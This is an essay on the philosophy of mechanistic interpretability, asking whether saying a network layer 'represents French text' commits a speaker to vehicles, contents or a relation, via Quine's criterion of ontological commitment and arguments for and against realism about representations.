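# Whether talk of internal representations in neural networks commits us to an ontology

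## What it means to say a network represents something

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. A programmer writes a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, such as recognising dogs in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. A person can learn almost nothing about how the network works by reading these numbers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work it out by studying what the network computes between input and output. They usually describe their findings in terms of representation, saying that a network represents French, a position on a chessboard, or the concept of refusal.

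Since long before neural networks existed, philosophers have debated how one physical thing, such as a brain state or a line on a map, can be about another. They also ask what a person who talks this way has to believe exists. An *ontology* is an account of what exists, or the list of things that exist according to some theory. The *ontological commitment* of a statement is whatever must exist for the statement to be true. "There is a dentist in the village" commits us to at least one dentist. The commitment of a sentence like "Layer 12 of this model has a feature that represents French text" is much less clear.

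### Layers, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. It does this in layers, which are stages of calculation that run one after another. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its results to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the total after layer 12 as the list of numbers for the original token plus everything that the first twelve layers have added to it.

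A list of numbers is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose layer 12 of a toy model produces two numbers, its activations, for each text, and a researcher picks the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. To score a text, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching entry of v and adds the results. A French text with activations (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and an English text with activations (1, −0.5) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. The score measures how far the activations extend in the direction of v. If the pattern holds across thousands of other texts, with French ones scoring high and the rest near zero, the researcher may well say that layer 12 represents whether a text is French.

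Researchers began by studying single numbers, each the output of one unit or "neuron". That sometimes works, but they turned to directions because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks hold more patterns than they have dimensions, so the patterns have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that researchers have yet to establish for large language models. They say the same of the broader idea that concepts correspond to directions, which fits some cases and fails in others.

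The example sentence is made up, but it resembles published claims. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) analyses a French feature direction at layers 23 and 29 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes French-specific features at layers 11 to 14, among others.

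### Finding a direction and testing it

One way to find v is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The researcher labels texts as French or not, and the probe learns a direction and a cut-off that separate the two groups. In the toy model, the rule "French if the score is above 1.4" would work. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, and that a very flexible probe may succeed by exploiting noise.

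A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network, and its job is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list that it learns during training. The training procedure penalises errors in rebuilding the vector and also penalises using many directions at once. In the toy model the French activations come apart like this:

(3, 1) = 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 × (0.8, −0.6)

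Here the first coefficient equals the earlier score because the two directions are at right angles. A real list has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and a direction's coefficient can differ from its score.

What comes out of the autoencoder is directions and coefficients, with no words attached. Somebody still has to look at the texts on which a given coefficient is high and decide what to call it. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for whole languages. They ran the same sentences in ten languages through several models, and for each direction they took its average coefficient on, say, French and subtracted its average on the other nine. The directions with the biggest differences became the French ones. (Different autoencoders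 can produce different lists for the same network, which will matter later.)

Both methods only observe. An *intervention* changes the activations on purpose, to see what happens to the output. The one that Deng and colleagues used, directional ablation, subtracts from the activations whatever part of them lies along v:

x′ = x − (v · x) v

For the French text that means (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), and the new score is 0. The English text, whose score was only 0.2, moves from (1, −0.5) to (0.88, −0.66). The network then continues its computation with the altered numbers. If its predictions get much worse on French and barely change on English, the direction contributed to its predictions on French. Deng and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models, as did Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*. Researchers can also add a multiple of v, which may push a model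 towards writing in French.

### Two things called "feature"

The word "feature" in the example sentence is ambiguous. Deng and colleagues use it for each direction in the autoencoder's list, so for them a feature is inside the network. Barez and colleagues also place it there, defining a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. But in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, who probed language models for French among many other things, define a feature as "an interpretable property of the input that would be recognizable to most humans". On that definition, the feature is being in French, which is a property of the text rather than the layer.

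Few people stick to one usage of "feature". Gurnee and colleagues themselves later write about "the model's" feature for politicians. In the blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher identifies the same inconsistency in two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly used "feature" for parts of the network, joined by weights, but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features". Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used it for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but also called features directions.

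Some authors distinguish features from the vectors that encode them in the network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, allow features to be properties of data, such as "is written in French", and call the vectors in the network feature directions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) likewise treats features as patterns in the input, which "feature vectors" encode. People who agree that features are internal must still choose what kind of internal thing they are. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count four candidates in the literature (single neurons, directions, entries in an autoencoder's dictionary, and parts of a circuit) and settle on a subspace, which is more general than any of them.

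The ambiguity of "feature" matters here because the question is what exists. Almost everyone grants that there are French texts and that a computer running a model computes certain numbers. Using "feature" for both makes it easy to go from "we found the feature" to "the feature is French text" to "we found French in the network", and the last is a new claim that nobody has argued for. In the example sentence, "feature" has to mean the pattern in the activations, because a layer can't be written in French.

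### Vehicle, content and what joins them

Philosophers of mind call the internal state that does the representing the *vehicle*, and what it represents the *content*. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the coastline is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same distinction to interpretability researchers, partly because it separates research on what a model represents from research on which parts of it do the representing. In the example, the vehicle is a state of layer 12, namely activations that reach far along v, and the content is French text. A third item, the *representation relation*, is whatever holds between a vehicle and its content when the first represents the second. It is easy to overlook because it is usually expressed only by the verb "represents".

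Researchers often pass over that third item quickly. For example, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) moves directly from a large score along a "furriness" direction to the model "representing the input as strongly involving furriness". The score is the result of arithmetic, but the conclusion is a claim about content and needs justification.

Correlation is the obvious candidate for what makes a network state represent something. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports Freiesleben's definition of representation, which includes the condition that the part of the model becomes active when instances of the concept appear in the input. This condition seems hard to do without, but correlation alone can't account for mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues found that their French neuron also fires on a French name in the middle of text in another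 language. Suppose that in the toy model an English sentence about Marseille scores 1.9. Given the same numbers, one could say either that the state represents French text and has misfired, or that it represents French text *or* things associated with France and has not misfired.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after Jerry Fodor, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must address it. If the content of a state is just whatever activates it, the state can never be wrong. For error to be possible, something besides the record of when the state fires has to determine its content. Williams and colleagues list some options: the state's relation to inputs, to the model's outputs, to its training examples or to its other internal states. These can lead to different conclusions about the Marseille sentence.

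Williams and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers sometimes also use "representation" in a much weaker sense, for any pattern of activations, whether or not it has a clear role in carrying content. In that sense (3, 1) and (1, −0.5) are both representations, though neither is a representation *of* anything in particular. Even researchers who do have content in mind apply different standards. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels and give the name "representation" to the lowest, which requires only that some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. Joshi and colleagues, taking refusal as their example, deny that being able to decode it from a layer justifies saying that the model represents refusal there. So two teams with identical probe results could disagree over whether the example sentence is true.

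### The question in three parts

Does the example sentence commit its speaker to a vehicle, to a content, or to a relation between them?

The activations that would serve as the representation's vehicle are physically present in the computer's memory, but that doesn't settle what it means to say that layer 12 *has* this feature. In one sense every layer has every direction, just as (0.6, 0.8) lies in the plane whether or not anyone trains a network. To be worth making, the claim must be about how the activations vary along the feature's direction, v, and probably also about what later layers do with the result.

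The content of a representation raises a different problem. French texts exist, so a commitment to them is uncontroversial, although Gurnee and colleagues remark that proving a neuron responds only to French would mean answering "thorny ontological questions (what *is* French?)". But a network might also have a direction for dragons, which don't exist. If that direction represents dragons, then representing something doesn't require it to exist, and it becomes unclear whether "French text" in the example refers to texts in the world or to an additional item, a content that the state carries.

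Most of the disagreement is about the relation, and whether it is a fact about the network that this state represents French text or just a description that suits the people studying it. Some interpretability researchers have raised this problem themselves. Barez and colleagues discuss it under the heading "The Ontology Question", and observe that calling something a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice. Joshi and colleagues distinguish *ontological faithfulness*, which an explanation has if it describes what is really there, from *instrumental adequacy*, which it has if it is useful for prediction and control. In their view, much of the field implicitly claims ontological faithfulness but demonstrates only instrumental adequacy.

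The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a test for what a statement commits its speaker to, but people who accept the same experiments still give at least five answers. Realists hold that the sentence, if true, commits its speaker to all three, because the network has states whose content does not depend on anybody's interests. Positivists keep the sentence for what it implies about probes and interventions, and think the further question of whether representations really exist is either empty or a question about which language to adopt. Wittgensteinians look at how researchers check the sentence and what they do once they accept it, and see no reason to assume that "represents" must name an inner object or an invisible link. Deflationists think the state in layer 12 is real and has real effects, but that researchers assign it the content "French text" because doing so helps them explain what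 the model does. Fictionalists think the sentence is useful but not literally true.

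## How to read a commitment off a statement

In *On What There Is* (1948), Quine proposed a test for what a speaker has to believe in, based on words like "something", "everything" and "there is" rather than on nouns. Nouns are a poor guide because people can use them without believing in what they seem to name. People who talk about the average family and its 1.9 children don't think this family lives somewhere, and people who deny that Pegasus ever existed aren't committed to the existence of a winged horse.

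### Quine's test

The first step is to put the statement into logical form. "Some dogs are white" becomes "there is an x such that x is a dog and x is white". The letter x is a *variable*, which works much like a pronoun, and the phrase "there is an x" *binds* it. Quine, following Bertrand Russell, also replaces each name with a description, so "Socrates is wise" becomes "there is an x such that x is Socrates and x is wise". After that, only the variables are left to refer to anything.

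The second step is to ask what the variables must range over for the statement to be true. For "some dogs are white", the range must include at least one white dog, but it needn't include whiteness or doghood, because no variable stands for either. In "some species are cross-fertile", the variable stands for a species, which is not any particular animal, so anyone who accepts the sentence accepts some abstract things. "There is a prime number between 1000 and 1010" commits us to a number, 1009.

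The third step is to look for a paraphrase that avoids the commitment. Quine thought that the sentence about species commits us to them only until somebody rewrites it so that it no longer assumes they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* gives the resulting rule that a theory is committed to a kind of thing if and only if every acceptable paraphrase of the theory into logic is committed to it too.

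All of this concerns what a theory requires, and what there actually is remains a separate question. Anyone can apply the test to astrology and find that astrologers need the planets to influence character, but it doesn't follow that they do. Quine's advice was to choose an ontology as scientists choose a theory, by taking the simplest scheme that fits experience. (Quine and Rudolf Carnap later disagreed about whether such a choice is a question of fact.)

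### The example sentence in logical form

"Layer 12 of this model has a feature that represents French text" becomes:

There is an x such that x is a feature in layer 12 and x represents French text.

The x is the vehicle. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing a vehicle is, but Joshi and colleagues note that all the candidates are parts of the model that one can intervene on. So the speaker is committed to the existence of at least one such part, though not to any particular one.

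The content is less straightforward, because there are several ways to write the second half. One way adds another variable: there is a y such that y is a French text and x represents y. This seems harmless for French texts, which exist, but it would make the matching sentence about the dragon direction false, because there are no dragons.

Another way is to treat "represents French text" as a single predicate, like "is white", with no variable for what the feature represents. The sentence then doesn't commit us to the existence of a content. Quine treats meanings similarly. He held that a word can be meaningful without there being an entity that is its meaning, and he thought it an illusion that such entities explain anything.

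This position becomes harder to maintain as researchers say more. If they report that layers 12 and 20 represent the same thing, then, taken at face value, they are saying that there is something, y, that both layers represent, and y now ranges over contents. In Quine's parallel case, we can say that houses and sunsets are red without believing in redness, but not that there is something they have in common.

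"Represents" is a predicate, so by Quine's test, using it doesn't commit anyone to an extra entity called representation, just as using "white" doesn't commit anyone to whiteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Quine's distinction between a theory's ontology and its *ideology*, the stock of concepts needed to state it. By this distinction, "represents" belongs to the ideology.

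The example sentence therefore commits its speaker, by Quine's test, to a vehicle, to a content only if other claims require one, and to no relation as a separate item. The relation still matters, because the sentence is true only if something in layer 12 represents French text, just as "Some dogs are white" doesn't require whiteness to exist but does require some dogs to be white. Quine's test doesn't specify what it takes for something to represent French text. Somebody who thinks that nothing in a computer represents anything will call the sentence false, however few entities it commits its speaker to.

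### Three paraphrases

A researcher who is uneasy about "represents" can try to do without it. There are three obvious candidates:

1. A probe reads French off layer 12.
2. Changing the activations along v changes whether the output is French.
3. There is a direction v with both properties.

The first statement quantifies over probes, activation vectors and the texts in some test set. The test set is easy to forget. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of this sort is well defined only once the researcher has fixed the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. Its example is GloVe, an older method of turning words into vectors, which scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and under 30% on a larger one.

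The first paraphrase is also odd because, taken literally, it became true on the day somebody trained a probe, although the model didn't change that day. The natural fix is to replace the probe with a function and say that there is a linear function of layer 12's activations that separates the French texts from the others. That can be true whether or not anyone has looked for the function, but a function is a mathematical object.

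The first step of the test turns the name v in the second paraphrase into "there is a vector that is v", even though the paraphrase itself doesn't contain "there is". The paraphrase also mentions changes, which may be entities too. Donald Davidson argued that sentences about actions quantify over events, because this explains why "John walked slowly" implies "John walked". "The team lowered the score at layer 12" implies "the team lowered the score" in the same way.

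Most of the changes that the second paraphrase covers are ones that nobody has made, so it is also a claim about what would happen if someone made them. David Lewis argued that talk of how things could have been commits us to possible worlds. A researcher can avoid that commitment with a neural network, because the probabilities it assigns to the next token are a fixed function of its activations. The researcher can state the claim as a fact about which probabilities that function gives for the altered activations. This again commits the researcher to a mathematical object.

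The third paraphrase is stronger than the first two together, because the best direction for reading French off the activations need not be the best one for changing the output. Lee and colleagues describe how Park and colleagues separate two hypotheses, one about measuring a concept with a linear probe and one about modifying it by adding a vector. Park and colleagues proved that the right measure of lengths and angles in the space unifies the two, and they included English to French among the concepts they tested. But their proof covers only the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into predictions, so we would need an experiment to find out whether one direction at layer 12 works for both measuring and modifying.

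Written out, the third paraphrase is:

There is a v such that v is a direction in the space of layer 12's activations, scores along v separate French texts from others, and moving the activations along v changes whether the output is French.

Every layer has every direction, so all the empirical content is in the two conditions. But v is a vector, and vectors are abstract. The chips hold electrical charges that encode the activations, but v itself may not be stored anywhere in the model. Someone who offers the third paraphrase has removed the word "represents" but is still committed to mathematical objects.

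Commitment to mathematical objects is hardly special to interpretability. Quine remarked that classical mathematics is "up to its neck in commitments to an ontology of abstract entities". The argument later known as the indispensability argument starts from there and holds that if the best scientific theories can't do without numbers and functions, people who accept those theories should also accept that numbers and functions exist. Interpretability researchers were using vectors before they said anything about French, so the third paraphrase gives them no new commitments.

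Those who want to avoid commitment to vectors too could follow a suggestion of Theodore Sider's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with "The number of Jupiter's moons is sixty-seven." The sentence seems to mention a number, but one can hold that it is true only because of facts about which bodies are near Jupiter and how they move. Sider's approach doesn't require anyone to be able to state those facts. One could likewise hold that statements about v are true because of facts about the charges in the chips, but this assumes, without showing, that suitable facts exist.

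### What a paraphrase has to keep

Paraphrase would be too easy if any rewording counted. The best-known worked example comes from a 1970 dialogue by David and Stephanie Lewis, in which a character who believes only in material things has to make sense of "there are holes in this piece of cheese". "The cheese is perforated" works as a paraphrase of that sentence but not of "there are seventeen holes in this piece of cheese", and inventing a new predicate for every number is hopeless. It works better to keep the "there are" and let it range over hole-linings, the bits of cheese around the holes, but the rules for counting holes don't match the rules for counting linings.

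Talk about features follows the same pattern. The first two paraphrases resemble "perforated", and they can handle the example sentence on its own. But researchers also say that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which requires something to count. The third paraphrase supplies directions, but too many of them. If v passes both tests, a direction a tenth of a degree away from v will almost certainly pass them too, and no researcher would call that a second French feature. Researchers need a rule for when two directions are the same feature before they can count features by counting directions.

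William Alston raised a more general objection in 1958. If a paraphrase has the same truth conditions as the original statement, both require the same things to exist, so rewording removes no commitment. If the truth conditions differ, showing that the paraphrase avoids a commitment doesn't show that the original does.

Quine avoided this problem by treating a paraphrase as a replacement for the original, not as a discovery of what it meant all along. The replacement is good enough if it serves whatever purposes of the original seem worth serving. A researcher who adopts the third paraphrase of the example sentence is therefore offering to stop relying on "represents", which works only if the paraphrase can serve those purposes. Adopting it does not show that the word carried no ontological commitment in the papers that use it.

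Researchers talk about representations mostly to explain what a model does. Suppose a model receives the opening of a French news story and continues it in French. A researcher explains this by saying that layer 12 represents the text as French and later layers use that representation. Williams and colleagues call this kind of explanation representational. In such an explanation, a component inside the system has the function of carrying information about something outside it, and so of driving appropriate behaviour.

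The first paraphrase can't replace this, because a probe may detect information that later layers ignore. The second connects the state to the output but leaves out what caused the state. The third includes both the cause and the effect. French prompts push the activations along v, and activations further along v make French output more likely. For the news story, the third paraphrase seems to leave nothing out.

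The English sentence about Marseille is a harder case. In the toy model it scored 1.9, above the probe's cut-off of 1.4. Suppose the model then answers in French. A researcher using the original vocabulary can say that layer 12 misrepresented an English text as French and that this error explains the unsuitable answer. A researcher using the third paraphrase can say that the score was high and that high scores lead to French output. This predicts the answer equally well, but it doesn't attribute an error to the model, unless "error" just means that the score disagrees with the researcher's own labels.

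Realists and deflationists disagree in large part about whether the third paraphrase loses anything. If the error is part of the explanation, the paraphrase can't replace the original, and anyone who wants the explanation is committed to states that really do represent. If researchers add the error by comparing the model with their own standards, the paraphrase loses nothing that matters. Quine's test raises this question but can't settle it, because the answer depends on what counts as a good explanation.

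### Objections to the test

Some philosophers reject the test itself. Jody Azzouni holds that "there is" carries no ontological commitment, in ordinary language or in science. On this view, "There is exactly one even prime number" is literally true even though numbers do not exist. As Kovacs explains in *Deflationary nominalism and puzzle avoidance*, Azzouni does not mean that numbers have some lesser kind of being, since he holds that things that don't exist have no properties at all. Azzouni also thinks that "there is" has only one meaning, which leaves open whether the thing exists. His criterion for existence is, roughly, independence from us.

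If Azzouni is right, the example sentence and all three paraphrases could be true even if neither features nor vectors exist, so the paraphrasing was unnecessary. A researcher could keep saying "there are thousands of features in layer 12" and, if asked whether features exist, reply that this is a separate question.

Kovacs argues that the gain is smaller than it looks. Hartry Field asked how mathematicians can be so reliably right about numbers, which have no causes or effects. Kovacs restates this puzzle using "there are" in Azzouni's uncommitted sense and finds it just as difficult, because numbers that don't exist are no easier to know about. The same argument applies to features. A person who says, without commitment, that there is a French feature in layer 12 must still explain why "French" is the right label and "French or associated with France" is the wrong one. Most of the trouble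 with the example sentence comes from "represents", and a new theory of "there is" doesn't address that.

A second line of criticism comes from naturalists, who think philosophy should be continuous with science. Haug (2014), in *Must Naturalism Lead to a Deflationary Meta-Ontology?*, starts from a "cheap" argument: there is an even prime; primes are numbers; therefore numbers exist. A similar argument is easy to make for representations: layer 12 has a feature that represents French text; whatever represents something is a representation; therefore representations exist. Under Quine's test, accepting the premises settles whether representations exist. Haug prefers to accept such arguments as sound but deny that they settle the ontological question.

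In *Naturalistic Metaphysics at Sea*, Haug argues that saying there are Xs is different from believing in Xs, and that Quine conflated the two partly out of a behaviourist distrust of mental states that few scientists now share. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó gives the example of scientists who thought that "sea serpent" referred to something in the oceans but held back from believing in sea serpents. Szabó thinks commitment to Xs also requires knowing what Xs are and being able to explain why they exist. Haug accepts the first condition but is unsure of the second. Under the first condition alone, many interpretability researchers would not yet be committed to features, since they haven't agreed on what features are.

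The other reason is historical and comes from Penelope Maddy. By 1900 atoms were well established in successful theories. On Haug's reading, scientists were right to believe that there were atoms and right to withhold full commitment until Jean Perrin's work made it possible to detect them. If Quine's test were enough to settle the matter, they should have been committed as soon as they accepted those theories.

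A defender of Quine can fairly reply that the test is about what a theory needs in order to be true, and that atomic theory needed atoms in 1900 whatever chemists thought of it. The history counts against a further idea, that evidence for a theory supports everything in it equally, and Haug grants that Maddy frames the point this way. So we can still use the test to work out what the example sentence requires, but it is much less convincing as a way of deciding what to believe based on one successful experiment.

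### A survey of what researchers assume

People who write about neural networks seldom put their claims into logical form, so readers have to infer their commitments from ordinary prose. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to do this systematically. Culcu searched four databases for well-cited papers from 2005 to 2025 that made explicit or implicit philosophical claims about learned representations. The search produced 27 papers, which Culcu cut to ten and then to five. The five include Zachary Lipton's essay on interpretability, a survey of interpretability methods and a paper on explaining reinforcement learning.

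Culcu put up to three questions to each paper. Does it treat neurons and features as things in their own right, or only as nodes in a web of relations? Does it treat the structure in a network as found, or as imposed by the design and the training? And if found, is the structure a pattern in particular data or something abstract and mathematical? The answers sort papers into four positions:

| Position | What it holds | Papers |
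|---|---|---|
| Structural idealism | People impose structures on experience in order to organise and predict it | 3 |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | Structures are abstract mathematical objects; entities exist but their place in a structure defines them | 1 |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structures exist | 1 |
| Structural realism | Structures exist independently in nature and scientists discover them | 0 |

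Culcu concludes from this that machine learning has overwhelmingly come to treat networks as tools that construct useful representations. Five papers can't support that conclusion, and Culcu concedes that the sample rules out statistical inference. One person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because they could be understood without specialist knowledge. The five include no studies that report particular features inside language models, which is where sentences like the example come from.

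Culcu's coding also has a problem. It takes verbs such as "uncover" and "reveal" as signs that a paper treats structure as found, and verbs such as "construct" and "build" as signs that it treats structure as imposed. But things that are built also exist, so a researcher who says that training constructs a French feature quantifies over features just as much as one who says that a probe uncovered it. The passage used to classify Lipton as an idealist is about why people want interpretations and what purposes these serve, which is compatible with almost any view of what is inside the network.

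Culcu's first question is closer to Quine's. Culcu describes the idealist papers as committed to network components as substantive entities, so at least three of the five count as accepting the vehicles, whatever they imply about the source of the structure.

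## Realism: representations as posits of successful science

Realists hold that "v represents French text" states a fact about the network, one that would be true even if no researcher had any use for it. Someone can accept the vehicle, granting that French texts score high along v at layer 12 and that later layers respond to the score, and still think that "represents French text" is only a handy description. Most arguments for realism come from the philosophy of science, where a standard question is whether to believe in electrons and other things that nobody can see.

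### The argument from success

Scientific realists believe in whatever our best-supported theories need to explain the evidence. Representations entered psychology as a posit of this kind. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, traces them to the break with behaviourism, when scientists began to explain behaviour by physical states of the brain that stand in for things outside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly regard the features of a neural network as unseen entities that, like subatomic particles, researchers must posit and then discover.

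Their case for believing in these entities adapts the no-miracles argument, which is closely associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The original goes like this:

1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new cases.
2. If the theories were very far from the truth, this success would be a miracle.
3. We should prefer a straightforward explanation of the success to a miraculous one.
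4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they posit are real.

GPS navigation depends on relativity, for example, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it kept working although relativity was badly wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then substitute a trained network for the theory. A network does roughly what a theory does: it condenses a great deal of data into a compact form and uses it to predict new cases. The first premise is now that networks are extremely good at this, whether the task is playing Go, writing code or continuing a text. The second is that their success would be a miracle if their internal states and computations didn't at least approximately correspond to things and regularities in the training data, and so in the world. The third premise is unchanged, and the conclusion is that the states do correspond to things in the world and that the network's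 computations are a useful guide to the structure of the task.

This makes it very plausible that a model that handles French well has something inside it that keeps track of French. But the parts of a network, unlike the terms of a theory, don't come with meanings. Physicists already used the word "electron" as a name for something, so the only question was whether it existed. With a direction in layer 12, somebody has to show that it has a meaning at all, which is what the realist hoped the argument would do.

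The disjunction problem shows why a model's success alone can't settle what its internal states represent. Suppose that 1,000 of the training texts score above the cut-off, of which 990 are French and ten are English texts about France. The state might represent French text, in which case it was wrong ten times. Or it might represent "French text or things associated with France", in which case it was never wrong. The model's predictions are the same either way, so its success is evidence against implausible contents, such as cookery, but doesn't distinguish between contents that apply to nearly the same texts.

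Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a more extreme version of this problem. They imagine a detector that has learned to pick out photographs of stop signs. Its training shows that it responds to some property S, which most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. S could be a very complicated relation among pixel values that no human language has a word for. Changes to a picture that a human viewer hardly notices can also make image classifiers fail, which suggests that S and being a stop sign are different properties. Cappelen and Dever raise this against people who want to talk about a system's reliability instead of its content, but it applies equally to an argument that infers content from reliability. A defender of the no-miracles argument can fairly reply that it supports only approximate correspondence, but "represents approximately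 French text" is a weaker claim than the one in the example sentence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the argument to researchers' explanations. They think that a trained network has an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of how its learned internal structures produce its outputs. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation not to roughly match the ur-explanation. One explanation that they think comes close describes how a network does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. They concede that the statistical tests in use may be much too weak to support the conclusion in other cases.

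The problem is that the conditions already include the term "representations". Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their definition of it from Jacqueline Harding, who sets three criteria. The activations must carry *information* about a property, so that a probe can detect it. The model must *use* that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. *Misrepresentation* must also be possible. If a researcher copies activations from a text that has the property into the run on a text that lacks it, the model should become more likely to process the second text as if it had the property. In the toy model, this means replacing the English text's (1, −0.5) with the French text's (3, 1) and checking whether the model continues as if the text were French.

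These tests are sensible and much stricter than a probe, but "French or associated with France" could also pass all three. A probe can detect it, removing it impairs the model, and copying (3, 1) into a text about gardening makes the model process that text like the high-scoring ones. An explanation that passes the tests probably has the mechanism right, but its label for the mechanism may still be wrong.

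A more general worry is that successful theories often mention things that don't exist. Hochstein, in *When Naturalisms Collide*, gives the examples of the ideal gas law and of models in evolutionary biology that assume infinitely large populations. Scientists find both extremely useful without believing that ideal gases or infinite populations exist. A realist can answer that physicists know the ideal gas is an idealisation of real gases, and so can explain why the law works. The same answer is more awkward for representation. Without the idealisation, the obvious candidate for what is really there in layer 12 is a pattern of activations with certain causes and effects, and everybody, realist or not, already accepts that such patterns exist.

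### The argument from observation

Thomson and Piccinini argued in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018) that representations began as theoretical posits, but that neuroscientists now routinely observe them in the laboratory, so they are as real as neurons. If they are right, we don't need to infer that representations exist from the success of the science that posits them. Their examples, as Drayson reports them, include retinal cells that fire in response to left-to-right motion, motor cortex neurons that fire more before the hand moves in a particular direction, and prefrontal neurons that keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

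Plenty of neural activity represents nothing, so Thomson and Piccinini need a way to tell which activity does. They give three criteria for sensory representations:

- the signal carries information about some state outside the system;
- a range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar outside states;
- the system uses the signals to guide its behaviour.

The criteria for motor representations concern future states. The signal must correlate with a later state of the body or its surroundings, similar signals must map onto similar later states, and the signals must cause the movements that bring those states about.

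Our French feature does well on the first and third sensory criteria. The second is harder to apply because it requires a range of outside states, and if a text is simply French or not, there are only two. A researcher would have to show more, perhaps that texts with a larger share of French words get higher scores. Drayson notes a similar difficulty for Thomson and Piccinini's own cases, since it is unclear how the firing of one neuron could have enough structure to mirror anything.

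Drayson's main objection is that no single meaning of "observe" meets both of this argument's requirements. If observing something means detecting it without interpreting the data, then nobody has observed a neural representation. Much of the evidence about maps in the human brain comes from functional MRI, which measures oxygen in the blood rather than neural activity. Its images come from subtracting one task's data from another's and averaging many scans. An electrode in a single neuron avoids this problem because it measures the cell's voltage directly. But to call that voltage a representation, a scientist has to check it against the criteria, which are themselves a theory of representation.

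If observing something only means inferring it from data with the help of a theory, then neuroscientists do observe representations. But then the argument from observation gives no reason to believe in them beyond the first argument, because the inference is only as good as the theory. Drayson compares it to concluding from puddles that it has rained, which is often a good inference but isn't seeing rain.

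Thomson and Piccinini's argument depends on a contrast between observed things and theoretical posits. All scientific observation involves some theory; a student has to learn what a neuron is before recognising one under a microscope. One might use this point to defend them, but it makes the contrast less important.

Artificial networks remove the practical half of the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can read every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. Nobody has to infer (3, 1) from blood flow. The other half remains, because (3, 1) is just a pair of numbers until somebody applies a criterion to it. Even the choice of instrument brings in theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.

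### The argument from manipulation

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers of science paid too much attention to theories and too little to what experimenters do. His best-known example is an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a supercooled ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons. "So far as I'm concerned, if you can spray them, they are real," he wrote in 1983. He defended *entity realism*, the view that we can have good reason to believe in a thing without believing any particular theory about it. He believed in electrons because scientists use them as tools to find out about something else.

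Many philosophers doubt that belief in a thing can be separated so neatly from belief in a theory about it. Drayson cites one who compares believing in a thing without a theory of it to believing in hobgoblins with no idea what they are like or what they do. Entity realists have answered by limiting their claim. Matthias Egg distinguishes a thing's "detectable" properties, the causal properties that instruments can measure, from the "auxiliary" ones that only a theoretical model attributes to it. He holds that only the detectable properties support entity realism. Bence Nanay thinks that we can learn about particular instances of a property from experiments without theory, but not about the property in general.

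Nanay has applied Hacking's idea to the mind. He argues that if we can manipulate mental representations in a way that directly affects behaviour, we have a strong case for believing in them, whatever we think of theories of the mind. His evidence comes from experiments on motor representations, the states that are supposed to control how we reach and grasp. The experimenters changed things such as an object's position or apparent size and measured the effect on people's arm movements and grip.

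Drayson replies that these experimenters manipulated the objects in front of their subjects, not a representation. Nanay infers that a representation inside the subject changed, since this best explains the new movement. Hacking's physicists, by contrast, acted on the electrons themselves. Someone who doesn't believe in representations can accept every result Nanay cites, and agree that something in the brain connects the object with the grip, without agreeing that it represents anything.

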